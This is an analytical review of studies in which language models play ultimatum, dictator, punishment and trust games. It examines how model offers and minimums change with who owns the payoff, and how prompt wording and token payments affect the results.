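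For AI responders, Araujo and Uhlig use a different threshold, which is the average minimum share that the same model said it would accept as the responder. Under this threshold, GPT-5 mini forwent 96% of the maximum when it advised a human against another AI, although its own stated minimum in that match-up was below 1%. Many of its offers were evidently smaller still. The textbook offer of one cent out of $10 is 0.1%, so it counts as a total loss even though it misses the threshold by only a few cents.

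These calculations indicate that a model competently maximizing the proposer's payoff would not offer a person 2% or 85% of the money, whoever owned it.

### Answers that went missing

Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers and limited every model except DeepSeek's to 200 tokens, the short chunks of text that a model produces one at a time. The required format put the rationale before the amounts, so a long rationale could use up the limit before the model stated an offer. Together, these rules would remove long-winded answers more often than short ones.

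Some models had many answers discarded. Assuming 100 runs per situation for every model except GPT-5 mini, the discarded answers included 400 of Llama 3.2 3B's 1,600. They also included 224 of the 800 Mistral gave when the payoff was its own, but only 76 of the 800 it gave when advising a human. The remaining answers can be compared safely only if the discarded ones would have contained similar offers, and the published figures are not enough to check that.

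### The same question in a dictator game

In a second test, economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford gave ten models three versions of a dictator game (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, *What Do LLMs Want?*). In their game, Player A offers part of a pot to Player B, who may refuse. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps the whole pot, so Player B can't punish a low offer and a selfish Player A offers nothing.

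Two of the prompts describe the game in the same words and differ only at the end. One says "You are Player A" and asks what the model chooses. The other asks the model to help Player A decide. The third prompt is written in the first person, with the user as the recipient. It says the pot "must be divided between us" and asks the model how much it will offer "to me".

The table shows the estimated offers when the model did not have to give a reason. Each model gave 120 answers in total, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

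| Model | Advises Player A | Plays as Player A | Plays against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 43.7% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 44.3% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 46.6% | 34.2% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.6% | 48.5% |
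| Phi-4 | 52.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 54.0% | 50.9% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models change the most. They recommend giving almost nothing when they are advisers, but give about half when they are players. The difference resembles the drop in Araujo and Uhlig's averages, and fear of refusal can't justify it, because Player A loses nothing if Player B refuses.

However, of the three prompts, only the adviser's gives the model an objective: "Remember that Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points." Offering zero is the correct choice under that objective. Scout may therefore have recommended zero because of that instruction, and it might have offered zero with its own money if it had received the same one.

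OLMo 2, Phi-4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving away about half even after reading that sentence, so their advice cannot be a considered attempt to serve Player A. Phi-4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers, and claimed to be maximizing its share. That argument would be reasonable in the ultimatum game, but in this game offering nothing would maximize its share. Cook and colleagues found that models' rationales often drew on research about ultimatum games, and some models seem to have answered as if they were playing one.

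Cook and colleagues also ran a benchmark they call the pie game, in which Player A splits the pot into two accounts and Player B picks one. An even split is both fair and the best selfish choice, since Player B would take the larger account. Nearly all offers were close to half under all three prompts. The change of role therefore matters mainly when fairness and payoff conflict. However, a model that answers "half" by default would make the same offers.

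### Other explanations for the gap

The most obvious explanation, other than a concern about who owns the money, is that the models are trying to help the user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of AI agents that act for one person among several, describes "help the current speaker" as the dominant objective for such agents. In Araujo and Uhlig's human-payoff prompt, the current speaker owns the money, so a helpful model should try to earn more for that person. The own-payoff prompt has no such person to help, and the only human it mentions may be the one who receives the offer.

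This explains the direction of the averages but leaves many of the actual offers unexplained. The most helpful offer is the one that earns the user most, which is neither 2% nor 85%. A helpful model could still recommend 2% if it wrongly believed that people accept any positive amount.

The first-person prompt in the Federal Reserve experiment tests more directly whether models give money away to please the user, because the user is the recipient. If they do, they should give the user more than they give Player B. Llama 4 Maverick gave the user 18 points more, and Phi-4 gave 9 points more. But Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user 28 points less, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 22 points less, and both Phi-4 Reasoning models also gave less. The two prompts differ in other wording as well, so these results don't rule out helpfulness as a cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

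Another possible explanation is that models give a different kind of answer when they act as advisers. Araujo and Uhlig's human-payoff prompt asks for help with "an economic problem" and for the amount the user "should" propose, while the own-payoff prompt asks "How much do you propose". A student who sees "economic problem" in an exam will probably give the textbook solution, even if he would split the money evenly in real life. GPT-5 mini's advice to offer about 2% fits this explanation better than it fits the goal of earning the user money. Llama 3.2 3B's advice to give away 85% of $10 fits neither explanation.

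The gap could also arise because the model is indifferent to its own payoff. If its own $10 does not matter to it, an offer of 90% is no more generous than one of 10%. The user's $10 might still matter, since doing well by the user is part of the task. Indifference would explain why Llama 3.3 70B gives away all of its own money at some stakes and none at another. It is a less natural explanation for GPT-5 mini, which keeps more than 80% of its own money when playing against a person. But an indifferent model could also keep the money because its training text contains the textbook solution, so offers alone cannot show whether a model is indifferent.

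Finally, some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from any of these motives. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of dictator games with language models, reports that slight changes to the user's prompt can significantly affect the decision, and therefore uses several neutral variations of each prompt. Araujo and Uhlig used only one wording for each pairing of owner and responder, so the gap might not appear if the prompts were paraphrased.

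### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

Araujo and Uhlig compare a model that chooses for itself with a model that advises a human. The missing case is a model that chooses on a human's behalf. If we write the offers in these three cases as S (the model chooses for itself), D (it chooses for a human) and A (it advises a human), then

A − S = (D − S) + (A − D)

D − S is the effect of the beneficiary, and A − D is the effect of the adviser's role. Suppose a model offers 40% of its own money (S) and advises a user to offer 10% (A). If it also offers 40% when it chooses for the user (D), the whole 30-point gap comes from the adviser's role. If it offers 10% instead, the gap comes entirely from the beneficiary. Araujo and Uhlig measured only A and S, so they can't distinguish these cases.

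Studies of people already use both parts of this design. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes to its participants an ultimatum game in which Participant A owns the money but has a language model make the offer, rather than just advise on it. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) had people play against an algorithm and varied whether its earnings went to a human. Participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up money when a human received the algorithm's earnings.

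Every version of the prompt could say that the language model decides how to divide $10 between two accounts, with only the named owner of the first account changing. The owner could be the model, the user, a stranger outside the conversation or another AI model. Including the stranger is useful because a tendency to please the user would not in itself lead the model to favor the stranger. The second account should belong to the same person in every version, and that person should never be the user. Any stated objective, such as earning as much as possible for the first account, should appear in every version or in none.

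The dictator game is the better setting for this comparison. In the ultimatum game, naming a different owner could change the model's guess about which offers the responder will accept, and so change its offer, even if the model cares equally about both owners. A control task with the same payoffs but no other player would help show whether the model is indifferent to its own payoff. The model could choose between $6 and $4 for an account that belongs either to itself or to the user. A model that reliably takes $6 for the user but chooses at random for itself would be treating its own payoff as irrelevant. A model that takes $6 for both would pass the control, though it might only be following the convention that more money is the right answer.

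## Do models demand a different minimum when the payoff is their own?

Some do, but not all in the same direction. When Araujo and Uhlig made their six models the responder, four gave a noticeably different minimum acceptable share for themselves than for a human user. Two set a higher minimum for themselves, one set a higher minimum for the user, and one switched between the two depending on the size of the stake. A selfish player would show almost no difference, because she would accept any positive amount and advise anyone else to do the same.

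### What a minimum costs

In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who won't accept less than $3 loses $2.50 by rejecting an offer of $2.50. Her minimum measures a demand for fairness more directly than a proposer's offer does, because the proposer may offer more to avoid rejection.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula converts the minimum into a value for α, the weight on being behind. If t is the minimum share, then

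α = t / (1 − 2t)

A minimum of 10% gives α = 0.125, 25% gives 0.5 and 40% gives 2. At 47%, α is about 7.8, and no value of α produces a minimum of exactly 50%. A player who insists on half of $10 would give up $4.99 to avoid getting two cents less than the other player, which looks more like following a rule than weighing money against the difference in payoffs.

A model that demands more for itself than for a user will therefore give up more of its own money by rejecting offers, which doesn't make it greedier.

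This reasoning assumes that the proposer doesn't learn the minimum before making the offer. If he did, and the responder could commit to it, even a selfish responder would announce a very high minimum to force a high offer. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts don't specify whether the proposer will see the answer, so a model could answer as if it were bargaining. The model also never receives an offer, so it never has to turn one down.

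### Six models and their minimums

The table gives each model's average minimum over all situations, then estimates for a $10 stake from the equation Araujo and Uhlig fitted to that model's answers.

| Model | Average | Own $10, person proposes | User's $10, person proposes | Own $10, AI proposes | User's $10, AI proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
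| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 7% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 12% | 35% | 19% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 16% | 27% | missing | 19% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 50% (at $1,000) | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 47% | 47% | 46% | 44% |

GPT-5 mini accepts almost any offer, and Mistral's minimum is nearly half, whoever receives the payoff. Gemma's estimated minimums differ most when a person proposes, at 12% for itself and 35% for the user. When another AI proposes, Gemma's minimum is higher for itself than for the user.

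The equation gives a minimum of 69% when Llama 3.2 3B plays for its own $10 against a person, but this probably doesn't reflect the model's actual answers. Araujo and Uhlig published two equations that cover this pairing, and they agree on its average only if the answers came from a $1,000 stake, where both give 50%. Llama gave only 597 usable answers and DeepSeek 710, while three of the other models gave about 1,400 each. DeepSeek seems to have given no usable answers for a user facing a human proposer, so its minimums for itself and for a user can be compared only when an AI proposes.

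The prompts for the two owners are more alike here than they were for proposers, because the user no longer mentions "an economic problem". But the model still has to name what it "would" accept for itself and what the user "should" accept. A person could sensibly answer that she should take $1 but would refuse it. Answers like that would make the model's minimum for itself higher than its minimum for the user, even if it treated both owners alike. This difference in wording can't explain why Gemma or Llama 3.2 3B sometimes sets a higher minimum for the user.

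### One dollar or half

Some of these minimums change more abruptly than the fitted lines show. When Gemma advises a user who faces a human proposer, its line starts at 35% for $10 and falls by 14.7 points with each tenfold increase in the stake, reaching −9% at $10,000. Actual minimums can't be negative, so if Gemma answered equally often at each stake, it must have recommended a minimum of about half for $10 and no more than 6% for any larger stake.

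The same calculation puts Gemma's own minimum at no more than 20% of $10, and at 4% to 10% on average over the three larger stakes. So Gemma demands much more for the user at $10, and more for itself above $10. Round numbers reproduce both lines exactly: 50%, 1%, 1% and 1% for the user, and 10%, 10%, 10% and 1% for itself. (The required answer was a number between 0 and 1, so Gemma's 1% may be a 0.01 that it meant as one cent.)

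The published figures for Llama 3.3 70B fit a minimum of $1 at every stake when a person offers the model money or an AI offers the user money. When another AI offers the model money, they fit a minimum of $1 for stakes of $10 and $100, but half the stake for $1,000 and $10,000. Taken literally, these figures mean the model would reject $4,999 of $10,000 from another AI but advise a user in the same position to accept $1.

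Llama 3.2 3B, from the same developer, does the reverse. When an AI proposes, Llama's advice to the user is to accept no less than half at every stake, while its minimum for itself averages only about 8%. A general tendency to value its own share more or less than a user's would not make the answers change with the stake and the proposer in this way. The changes look more like a switch between two stock answers, "take anything" and "insist on half".

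### Accepting anything and still sharing

A minimum close to zero is ambiguous too. A selfish responder accepts $1, but so does one who cares only about the proposer, because a refusal would cost the proposer $9. To tell them apart, we have to look at what the same player offers.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-7B as both proposer and responder. It is an older, smaller model than the Gemma that Araujo and Uhlig used. They ran each setting 100 times, with pools of 2 to 10 units and offers in whole units. The model's minimum, defined as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time, was close to one unit, the smallest positive offer possible. As proposer, it offered an average of 46% to 48% of the pool in the versions that named the players' genders.

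From these answers, Corazzini and colleagues estimated an α (the weight on being behind) of 0.454 and a β (the weight on being ahead) of 0.542 for Gemma-7B. Their benchmarks for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. People mostly mind being behind more than being ahead, but Gemma-7B appears to put more weight on being ahead.

The estimate of α, 0.454, doesn't fit the behavior it is meant to describe. A player with that α would refuse anything under 2.4 units out of 10, but a player who accepts one unit has an α of at most 0.125, and possibly zero. Correcting the estimate would widen the gap between α and β.

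The model clearly tolerates being behind, but the evidence that it is averse to being ahead is weaker. Corazzini and colleagues estimated this aversion (β) from the model's ultimatum offers, which may also reflect the risk of refusal.

The same experiment comes close to changing who receives the payoff. In some runs, the prompt gave the model the identity of a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. The minimum then rose by about half a unit, to 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. The model may portray a named person as slightly prouder than an unnamed player, though the rise is small given that offers come in whole units.

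### Paying to punish someone else's unfairness

The lowest offer a responder will accept is a price only if the responder counts the refused money as a loss. In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much losing points affects models' choices in a different game, where the model isn't the victim. Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, who has to accept. The model is Player 3, an observer with 10 points of its own. It can leave the division alone, or spend some of its points to reduce Player 1's earnings to zero, which gives Player 2 nothing extra.

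The divisions ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 and the cost of punishing from 0 to 9 points, making 60 combinations. Wu and colleagues gave them to 1,017 people and to 1,017 simulated participants for each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each simulated participant received the age, gender and personality scores of one of the real people. The model was therefore spending points labelled as its own in the prompt, but in the role of a particular person. Each point added 0.01 yuan to the people's pay, while the models' points were worth nothing.

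All four models punished more often than people did. For the same division and cost, o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models accepted 15:15 but punished 16:14 at a high rate, and that rate stayed about the same up to 20:10.

The models also gave less weight to the cost, and were inclined to punish even when the division was only slightly unequal and punishing was expensive. Inequality aversion can't justify such punishment. At 16:14, Player 3 is 6 points behind Player 1 and 4 behind Player 2. If she pays 9 of her 10 points to punish, she ends up 1 ahead of Player 1 and 13 behind Player 2, so the gaps between her and the other players add up to 14 points instead of 10.

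GPT-3.5 even punished more often when it had to give up more points to do so, so losing points can hardly have deterred it. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason through a problem before answering, were more sensitive to the loss of points than the other two models, but less sensitive than people. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models apply a learned rule, "punish unfairness", and that having no real stakes may make them more rigid. Similar reasons could explain why Mistral demands nearly half, whoever owns the money and whatever the stake.

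Wu and colleagues' main claim is that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. They asked the players to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were after seeing the division. Being asked made people punish somewhat more, and it had a larger effect on three of the models, which the researchers take as causal evidence for their claim. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative rating chooses an action to match. To check that the act of rating wasn't responsible, Wu and colleagues gave some people an arithmetic question in the same format, and it didn't increase punishment. The main results include no such comparison for the models.

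Emotional wording can also change how a model responds to unfair offers made to it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced an emotion in the prompt before asking models to accept or reject unfair ultimatum offers. Most models rejected more offers after sadness or disgust than after a neutral prompt. Psychologists have reported the same pattern in people, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have learned it from descriptions of those experiments. The payoffs were the same whichever emotion was induced, so the minimum a model states in response to one prompt may depend on what else that prompt contains.

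### What people think a model may refuse

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measured whether people accept a model's refusals when it plays for a user, using a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is on a four-point scale, which the researchers convert to values from −1 to 1. They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating, so they have a reason to report what they think others believe instead of their own opinion.

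In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it was for a dictator to divide £10 in each of the 11 possible whole-pound ways. Half read that a person made the decision, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated the even split as the most appropriate, but the group that read about a model gave lower ratings to all eight divisions that gave the recipient £7 or less.

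The largest differences were 0.21 for a gift of £4 and 0.20 for the even split, both less than a third of the 0.67 between neighboring points on the scale. Participants rated the even split lower even though nobody can object to it as stingy, so part of what they disliked must have been the delegation itself.

The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject each possible ultimatum offer. Some read about two human players, some about a model responding for a person, and some about a model proposing for a person. Overall, participants did not rate a model's refusals significantly differently from a person's (z = −1.37, p = 0.171). The researchers had expected people to object to a model turning down a human's offer, on the view that a tool should accept any offer.

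People may still judge a model's refusal differently from a person's. For offers of 0, 1 and 2 out of 10, participants rated the model's refusal 0.08 to 0.11 lower. None of these gaps was significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 offers, but they had planned the sample to detect larger effects. If people do object slightly to models refusing, the objection seems to concern the lowest offers, which people themselves refuse most often. The participants judged only models acting for a person, never one that refused money offered to itself.

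When the model was the proposer, people thought it no more appropriate to reject its low offers than a human's, but more appropriate to reject its generous ones. The difference grew from 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 to 0.17 for an offer of 10. The researchers' explanation is that an overgenerous model is unfair to the person it represents. Llama 3.2 3B's advice to give away 85% of a user's $10 would fall in this range, and a responder who rejected that offer would leave the user with nothing instead of $1.50.

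## What happened when a model was paid in tokens?

In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) promised an OpenAI model a payoff of additional usage of the model itself, which would actually be purchased. In a trust game, the model chose the trusting option much more often when the prompt described the purchase as real than when it described the purchase as hypothetical. As far as they knew, nobody had offered a model such a payment before. But the prompt was the model's only source of information about the payment, so the experiment may have measured its response to the prompt's wording.

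### Buying usage as a reward

OpenAI sells access to its models by the token. The price for text-davinci-003, the model in the experiment, was $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, so $10 bought 500,000. At a stake of $10, the experimenter told the model that he would buy 500,000 tokens "to use your services" if it wrote "B". If it wrote "A", he would buy between 0 and 1,500,000 tokens. The prompt ended by asking which letter the model would write.

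A is the trusting choice, because it gives up a guaranteed 500,000 tokens and lets the experimenter decide how many to buy, up to three times that number. B is like a trustor keeping her money. The experimenter, Tim Johnson, was one of the two researchers, and he paid with his own money instead of a research budget so that he also had something to lose.

Johnson and Obradovich wanted to pay the model because a model that is asked whether it trusts people can answer yes without risking anything. Economists pay their human subjects partly to get around this problem. The researchers thought it reasonable to expect a model to express trust when nothing depended on its answer, and less trust when something did.

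To test this, they also wrote a version in which the experimenter "hypothetically" buys the tokens. Both versions had a non-social control, a task with the same range of payoffs but no decision by another player. In the control, A meant that a randomizing device would pick the number of tokens. The model saw each of the four conditions at 110 stakes, from $5.30 to $16.20 in ten-cent steps. This range covers the middle half of the inflation-adjusted stakes in Johnson (a different Johnson) and Mislin's collection of human trust games. The researchers typed these 440 prompts in by hand, then repeated the whole experiment using an automated program and more uniform wording.

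### What the model chose

The table shows how often the model chose A, out of 110 trials in each cell.

| Who decides the amount after A | How the prompt describes the purchase | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | Real | 103 | 77 |
| The experimenter | Hypothetical | 26 | 45 |
| A randomizing device | Real | 0 | 0 |
| A randomizing device | Hypothetical | 10 | 3 |

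In both experiments, the model chose A more than half the time only in the trust game with a real purchase. The difference between the real and hypothetical conditions is too large to be chance in either experiment. For the second experiment, the 2022 paper reports a chi-squared statistic of 8.49, which seems to be copied from another comparison. Recalculating from the counts gives about 17.7, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

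The researchers preregistered both experiments but label the comparisons in the first one exploratory. The second experiment is therefore the better test, and its gap was smaller, at 29 percentage points instead of 70.

The size of the stake made no detectable difference in any condition. Johnson and Obradovich conclude that the model behaves trustingly if any incentive is present. But the largest stake was only about three times the smallest, and A always offered up to three times as much as B. Someone who wanted tokens would have little reason to answer differently at $16 than at $5, so the lack of a difference is not evidence for or against an interest in payoffs.

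### The gamble the model refused

The randomizing device served to rule out simpler explanations for the A answers in the trust game. A model that favored uncertain options, or the letter A, would have chosen A in that task too, but the model chose B in all 220 trials in which the purchase was described as real. Something in the description of the experimenter's decision therefore produced the A answers.

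But those 220 answers don't show that the model was trying to get as many tokens as possible. Call the certain amount X, and suppose the device is equally likely to pick any amount from zero to 3X. The gamble then pays 1.5X on average, and a player who only wants tokens takes it. Even a fairly cautious player does. If the value of an amount r is its square root, the average value of the gamble is

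(2/3)√(3X)

This is worth as much as a guaranteed 4X/3, still a third more than X. Refusing every time takes considerable caution or a suspicion that the device is rigged. Suspicion is possible because the researchers deliberately left the device unspecified, so that the model would face uncertainty rather than known odds. A habit of recommending the safe option would also produce the same answers.

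The trust game makes the refusals harder to explain. At the usual human rate of return, trusting the other player yields about 1.1X on average. If the model expected Johnson to behave like a typical trustee, it turned down the better bet and accepted the worse one. It may have expected him to be much more generous, but nobody asked it to predict what he would do. The 2022 paper doesn't report how many tokens he bought after any of the 180 trusting choices with a real purchase, so we cannot tell whether trusting him was a good decision.

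### One word fewer

In the first experiment, the trust prompt with a real purchase began with the word "Currently". In the second, the researchers dropped that word and sent the prompt automatically. Those were the only intended changes to this condition, and the share of trusting answers fell from 94% to 70%.

Under the hypothetical prompt, trusting answers moved the other way, rising from 24% in the first experiment to 41% in the second. The first version of the prompt included three reminders that the purchase was imaginary. The second dropped the last of these, which was in the closing question, "What would you write in that hypothetical scenario". The method of querying also changed, so the missing reminder may not be the whole cause. Still, answers within the same condition shifted by 24 and 17 points between experiments, not much less than the 29-point gap that remained between real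 and hypothetical.

The wording is an obvious candidate to explain that remaining gap. The hypothetical prompt opens with "Imagine that I hypothetically will buy", as a puzzle or exam question might, and a cautious answer suits an exam question. The prompt with the real purchase reads more like a message from a customer.

Dong and colleagues divide a prompt into features that determine the payoffs, such as the stake and the rules, and features that don't, such as whether a player is called "Employee 47" or "Player A". On average, the second kind mattered less when the models reasoned step by step before answering, though not in every case. The word "hypothetically" belongs to both kinds, because it removes the payoff and also changes the style of the text. An experiment that uses it to remove the payoff therefore can't show which change the model responded to.

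Several prompts could help separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the wording. One could state, without the word "imagine," that no tokens will be bought. Another could promise a real purchase but phrase it as a thought experiment. If the answers followed the wording rather than the stated payment, the incentive would have had little to do with the result.

### What the purchase itself could do

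Suppose Johnson had sent exactly the same prompts about a real purchase and then bought nothing. The model would have read the same text, and its chance of writing A would have been the same, because it answered before any tokens were bought. In symbols,

P(A | prompt, tokens bought later) = P(A | prompt, no tokens bought)

The comparison between the two versions therefore estimates the effect of telling the model that the payment is real. The purchase cannot have caused the trusting answers, but it makes the prompt honest, which matters to experimental economists because they have a long-standing rule against deceiving their subjects.

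Human subjects are also paid after they choose, and they also rely on what the experimenter tells them. But they later receive the cash, and they have been paid or cheated before. OpenAI limited how fast anyone could buy tokens, so Johnson and Obradovich describe the payment to the model as ongoing and promise to complete it. The model chose the certain amount in every real trial with the randomizing device, and those trials alone committed the researchers to $1,182.50 of tokens in each experiment, or about 118 million tokens across both.

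It is not clear what the model gains from the tokens. The money goes to OpenAI, and the model gets more text to process. The offer is similar to a customer promising a salaried translator to order more translations from her employer. She might welcome that if more orders made her job safer or if she enjoyed the work, but we would need to know whether either was true. Johnson and Obradovich give no independent evidence that the model is better off with more usage, and they hedge the claim that it responds to incentives with the phrase "to whatever extent is possible for a machine".

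An interesting control would be for the experimenter to promise to buy tokens from a rival company's model instead. If the model being tested were just as trusting, a preference for more usage of itself could hardly explain its answers.

### A trust game with nothing to gain from trust

The prompt also never says that the experimenter gains anything by keeping the tokens or the money. A trust game needs this, because the model can trust him only if it sees that he would profit by letting it down. Buying 1,500,000 tokens is no sacrifice for a customer who finds the usage worth the price, even though a reader could guess that people prefer to spend less. For such a customer, "somewhere between 1,500,000 and 0" is just a vague order for tokens.

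Suppose instead that the usage is worthless to him and every purchase is a gift to the model. He has set aside $30, and the certain amount is $10. If the model writes B, it gets $10 and he keeps $20. If it writes A and he buys $15 worth, it gets $15 and he keeps $15. The two amounts add up to $30 either way.

In a standard trust game, sending money increases the total, so both players can end up with more than if the trustor had kept her money. This gives the trustee a reason to feel grateful and the trustor a reason to expect gratitude.

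Johnson's offer to triple the tokens creates no new wealth. He is better off after A only if he buys less than $10 worth, in which case the model has lost by trusting him. In choosing A, the model therefore relies on his generosity alone, without the shared gain that makes reciprocity attractive to people. The model probably didn't work out the experimenter's side of the deal, though its answer might be a sign of extraordinary trust.

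Johnson and Obradovich write that they studied trust-like behavior, not whether the model has any concept of trust. They tested one model with one kind of incentive, and the model could only keep all its tokens or give them all up. They suggest letting it send part of its tokens, trying other incentives, and repeating the experiment with other models, especially because the result was the opposite of what cheap talk would predict. The title of the journal version, *Measuring an artificial intelligence language model's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024), drops the word "agent".

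### Sharing tokens with someone else

The same two researchers also promised token payments to four OpenAI models of the same period in a dictator game. This design is a better test of whether a model tries to increase its payoff, because its controls have a clearly best answer.

In those controls, the model's choice affects nobody else. The model chooses its payoff from a range, and the question asks either how many tokens it accepts or how many it refuses. A model that maximizes its tokens accepts all of them in the first form and refuses none in the second. Using both forms identifies a model that just writes the largest number it has seen, because it would pass the first and fail the second.

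The most capable of the four models chose the largest payoff in 92% of these trials. None of the other three did so in more than half. Only the most capable model's gifts in the dictator game can therefore be interpreted, because a gift is a sacrifice only if the player would otherwise have kept the tokens. A model that gives up 30% of the tokens when it is alone and gives away 30% when there is a recipient hasn't been generous, because the recipient made no difference to how much it kept.

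The model's median gift to other AI models was between 32% and 36% of the tokens. It gave less to the human experimenter (a median of 22%) and to an anonymous charity (24%). These medians are all close to the average human gift, though medians and averages aren't directly comparable. None fits the Fehr–Schmidt prediction of giving either nothing or half.

The model took everything when alone and shared when someone else was present. The researchers reasonably describe this behavior as consistent with self-interest and altruism, but a model that had learned how people usually answer such questions would do the same. People take all the money when nobody else is involved, and they give away part of it in a dictator game.

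The smaller gifts to the human and the charity don't establish that the model favors AI recipients, because the recipients differ in other ways. The experimenter pays for the tokens, so a gift to him is more like a refund, and there is less reason to be generous to him. The ultimatum results of Gu and of Araujo and Uhlig don't support a general preference for AI recipients either.

The controls have the same weakness as the trust experiment. A model that understood the instructions would pick the larger number of tokens whether or not it wanted them, and paying for the tokens doesn't change that.

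### Trust games with newer models

No published experiment appears to have repeated the token payment with a model from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, so any repetition would have to use a different model. Newer trust games use hypothetical payoffs, but some measure things that the 2022 experiment didn't, such as what the model expects to get back.

If a trustee returns a fraction r of a tripled transfer, each dollar sent brings back 3r dollars, so a sender can expect a profit only if they expect r to be above one third. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked 20 models to estimate r. In human studies, r averages 0.372, barely above break-even, with a standard deviation of 0.114. If the study averages are roughly normally distributed, senders lost money on average in more than a third of the studies.

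Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of predictions for each model, each 30 rounds long. In each round, a prompt shows the model what five trustees returned, and the model predicts the fraction that the next one will return. A program then invents five new trustees who return about that fraction, and a fresh prompt shows them to the model. After enough rounds, the predictions no longer depend on the starting numbers and reflect the model's own assumptions.

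GPT-4.1's forecasts of how much trustees return came closest to the human pattern. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than people make. Forecasts from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, as if the models were switching between a generous trustee and a selfish one. The prompt asked the models to imagine being a behavioral economics researcher and forecast someone else's behavior, so a low forecast doesn't show that a model is selfish, though a selfish trustor who made that forecast would keep her money.

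Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee and compared its returns with three forecasts. The forecast based on assumptions elicited from the model had a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the forecast based on human data and 0.161 for the one that treated every fraction as equally likely. The advantage over the human-data forecast is small, and the result covers only one model.

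In another experiment, the models' transfers did not match their stated expectations. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two models with public weights. They trained some copies on thousands of invented documents in which people mostly use AI assistants to help others, and other copies on matching documents in which people mostly use them to exploit others. Each copy then played as a trustor with $10.

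After the documents about exploitation, OLMo predicted that a stranger would return $13.20 if sent the full $10, but it sent only $1.10. After the documents about helping, it predicted $12.60 and sent $3.40. A player who wanted money and believed either forecast would have sent far more, unless she was very averse to risk. OLMo also sent less when its forecast was higher, the opposite of what a player acting on her forecast would do. Kumar and colleagues asked for the forecast and the transfer in separate prompts, so perhaps neither answer influenced the other.

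In a more informative version of the non-social control, the trustor sees a record of ten earlier exchanges, and either the other player or a random device decides how much comes back. The amounts in the record are the same in both cases. The figures are Qwen3-32B's average transfers out of $10.

| Earlier returns | Who decides the return | After documents about helping | After documents about exploitation |
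|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Low | A person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Low | A random device | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The last row is odd because Qwen trained on exploitation refused to send money to a person who had returned little, but sent most of it to a device with the same record. This could be sensible if the model attributed the device's low returns to bad luck, which doesn't predict the next draw. But ten poor returns in a row should raise doubts about the device, and a trustor who only wanted money would have held back in both cases.

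The copies trained on helping sent a person nothing after seeing three low returns, but $4.30 after seeing ten. An interest in the payoff would not explain why they sent more after seeing more evidence of being exploited.

OLMo repeated only part of the pattern. After the documents about exploitation, it too sent more to the device with the low returns ($3.50) than to the person ($1.50), but after the documents about helping, it sent the device even more ($6.50). In 2022, text-davinci-003 had instead accepted the uncertain offer from a person and refused the one from a device. The tasks differ, since text-davinci-003's device had no record, but language models evidently don't always prefer a human counterpart.

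Paying for answers was meant to test whether a model is sincere when it says it trusts its partner. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, found that the trust a model reports can differ from the trust it shows in its choices, even without payment. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 play investment games with another copy of the same model, after trying to build trust between the two in 24 ways, such as small talk or a shared history. The models also answered a questionnaire about how much they trusted their partner. In games with a $1,000 budget, the methods that raised questionnaire scores most tended to raise investment least, with rank correlations between −0.27 and −0.54. With budgets of $10 and $100,000, the two effects were almost unrelated.

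The stakes in these games covered a much wider range than those in the 2022 experiment. Without any trust-building, the models generally invested a smaller share as the budget grew, which Buyl and colleagues compare to human caution when there is more to lose. But the $100,000 existed only in the prompt, and most investments were nothing, everything or a simple fraction such as a half.

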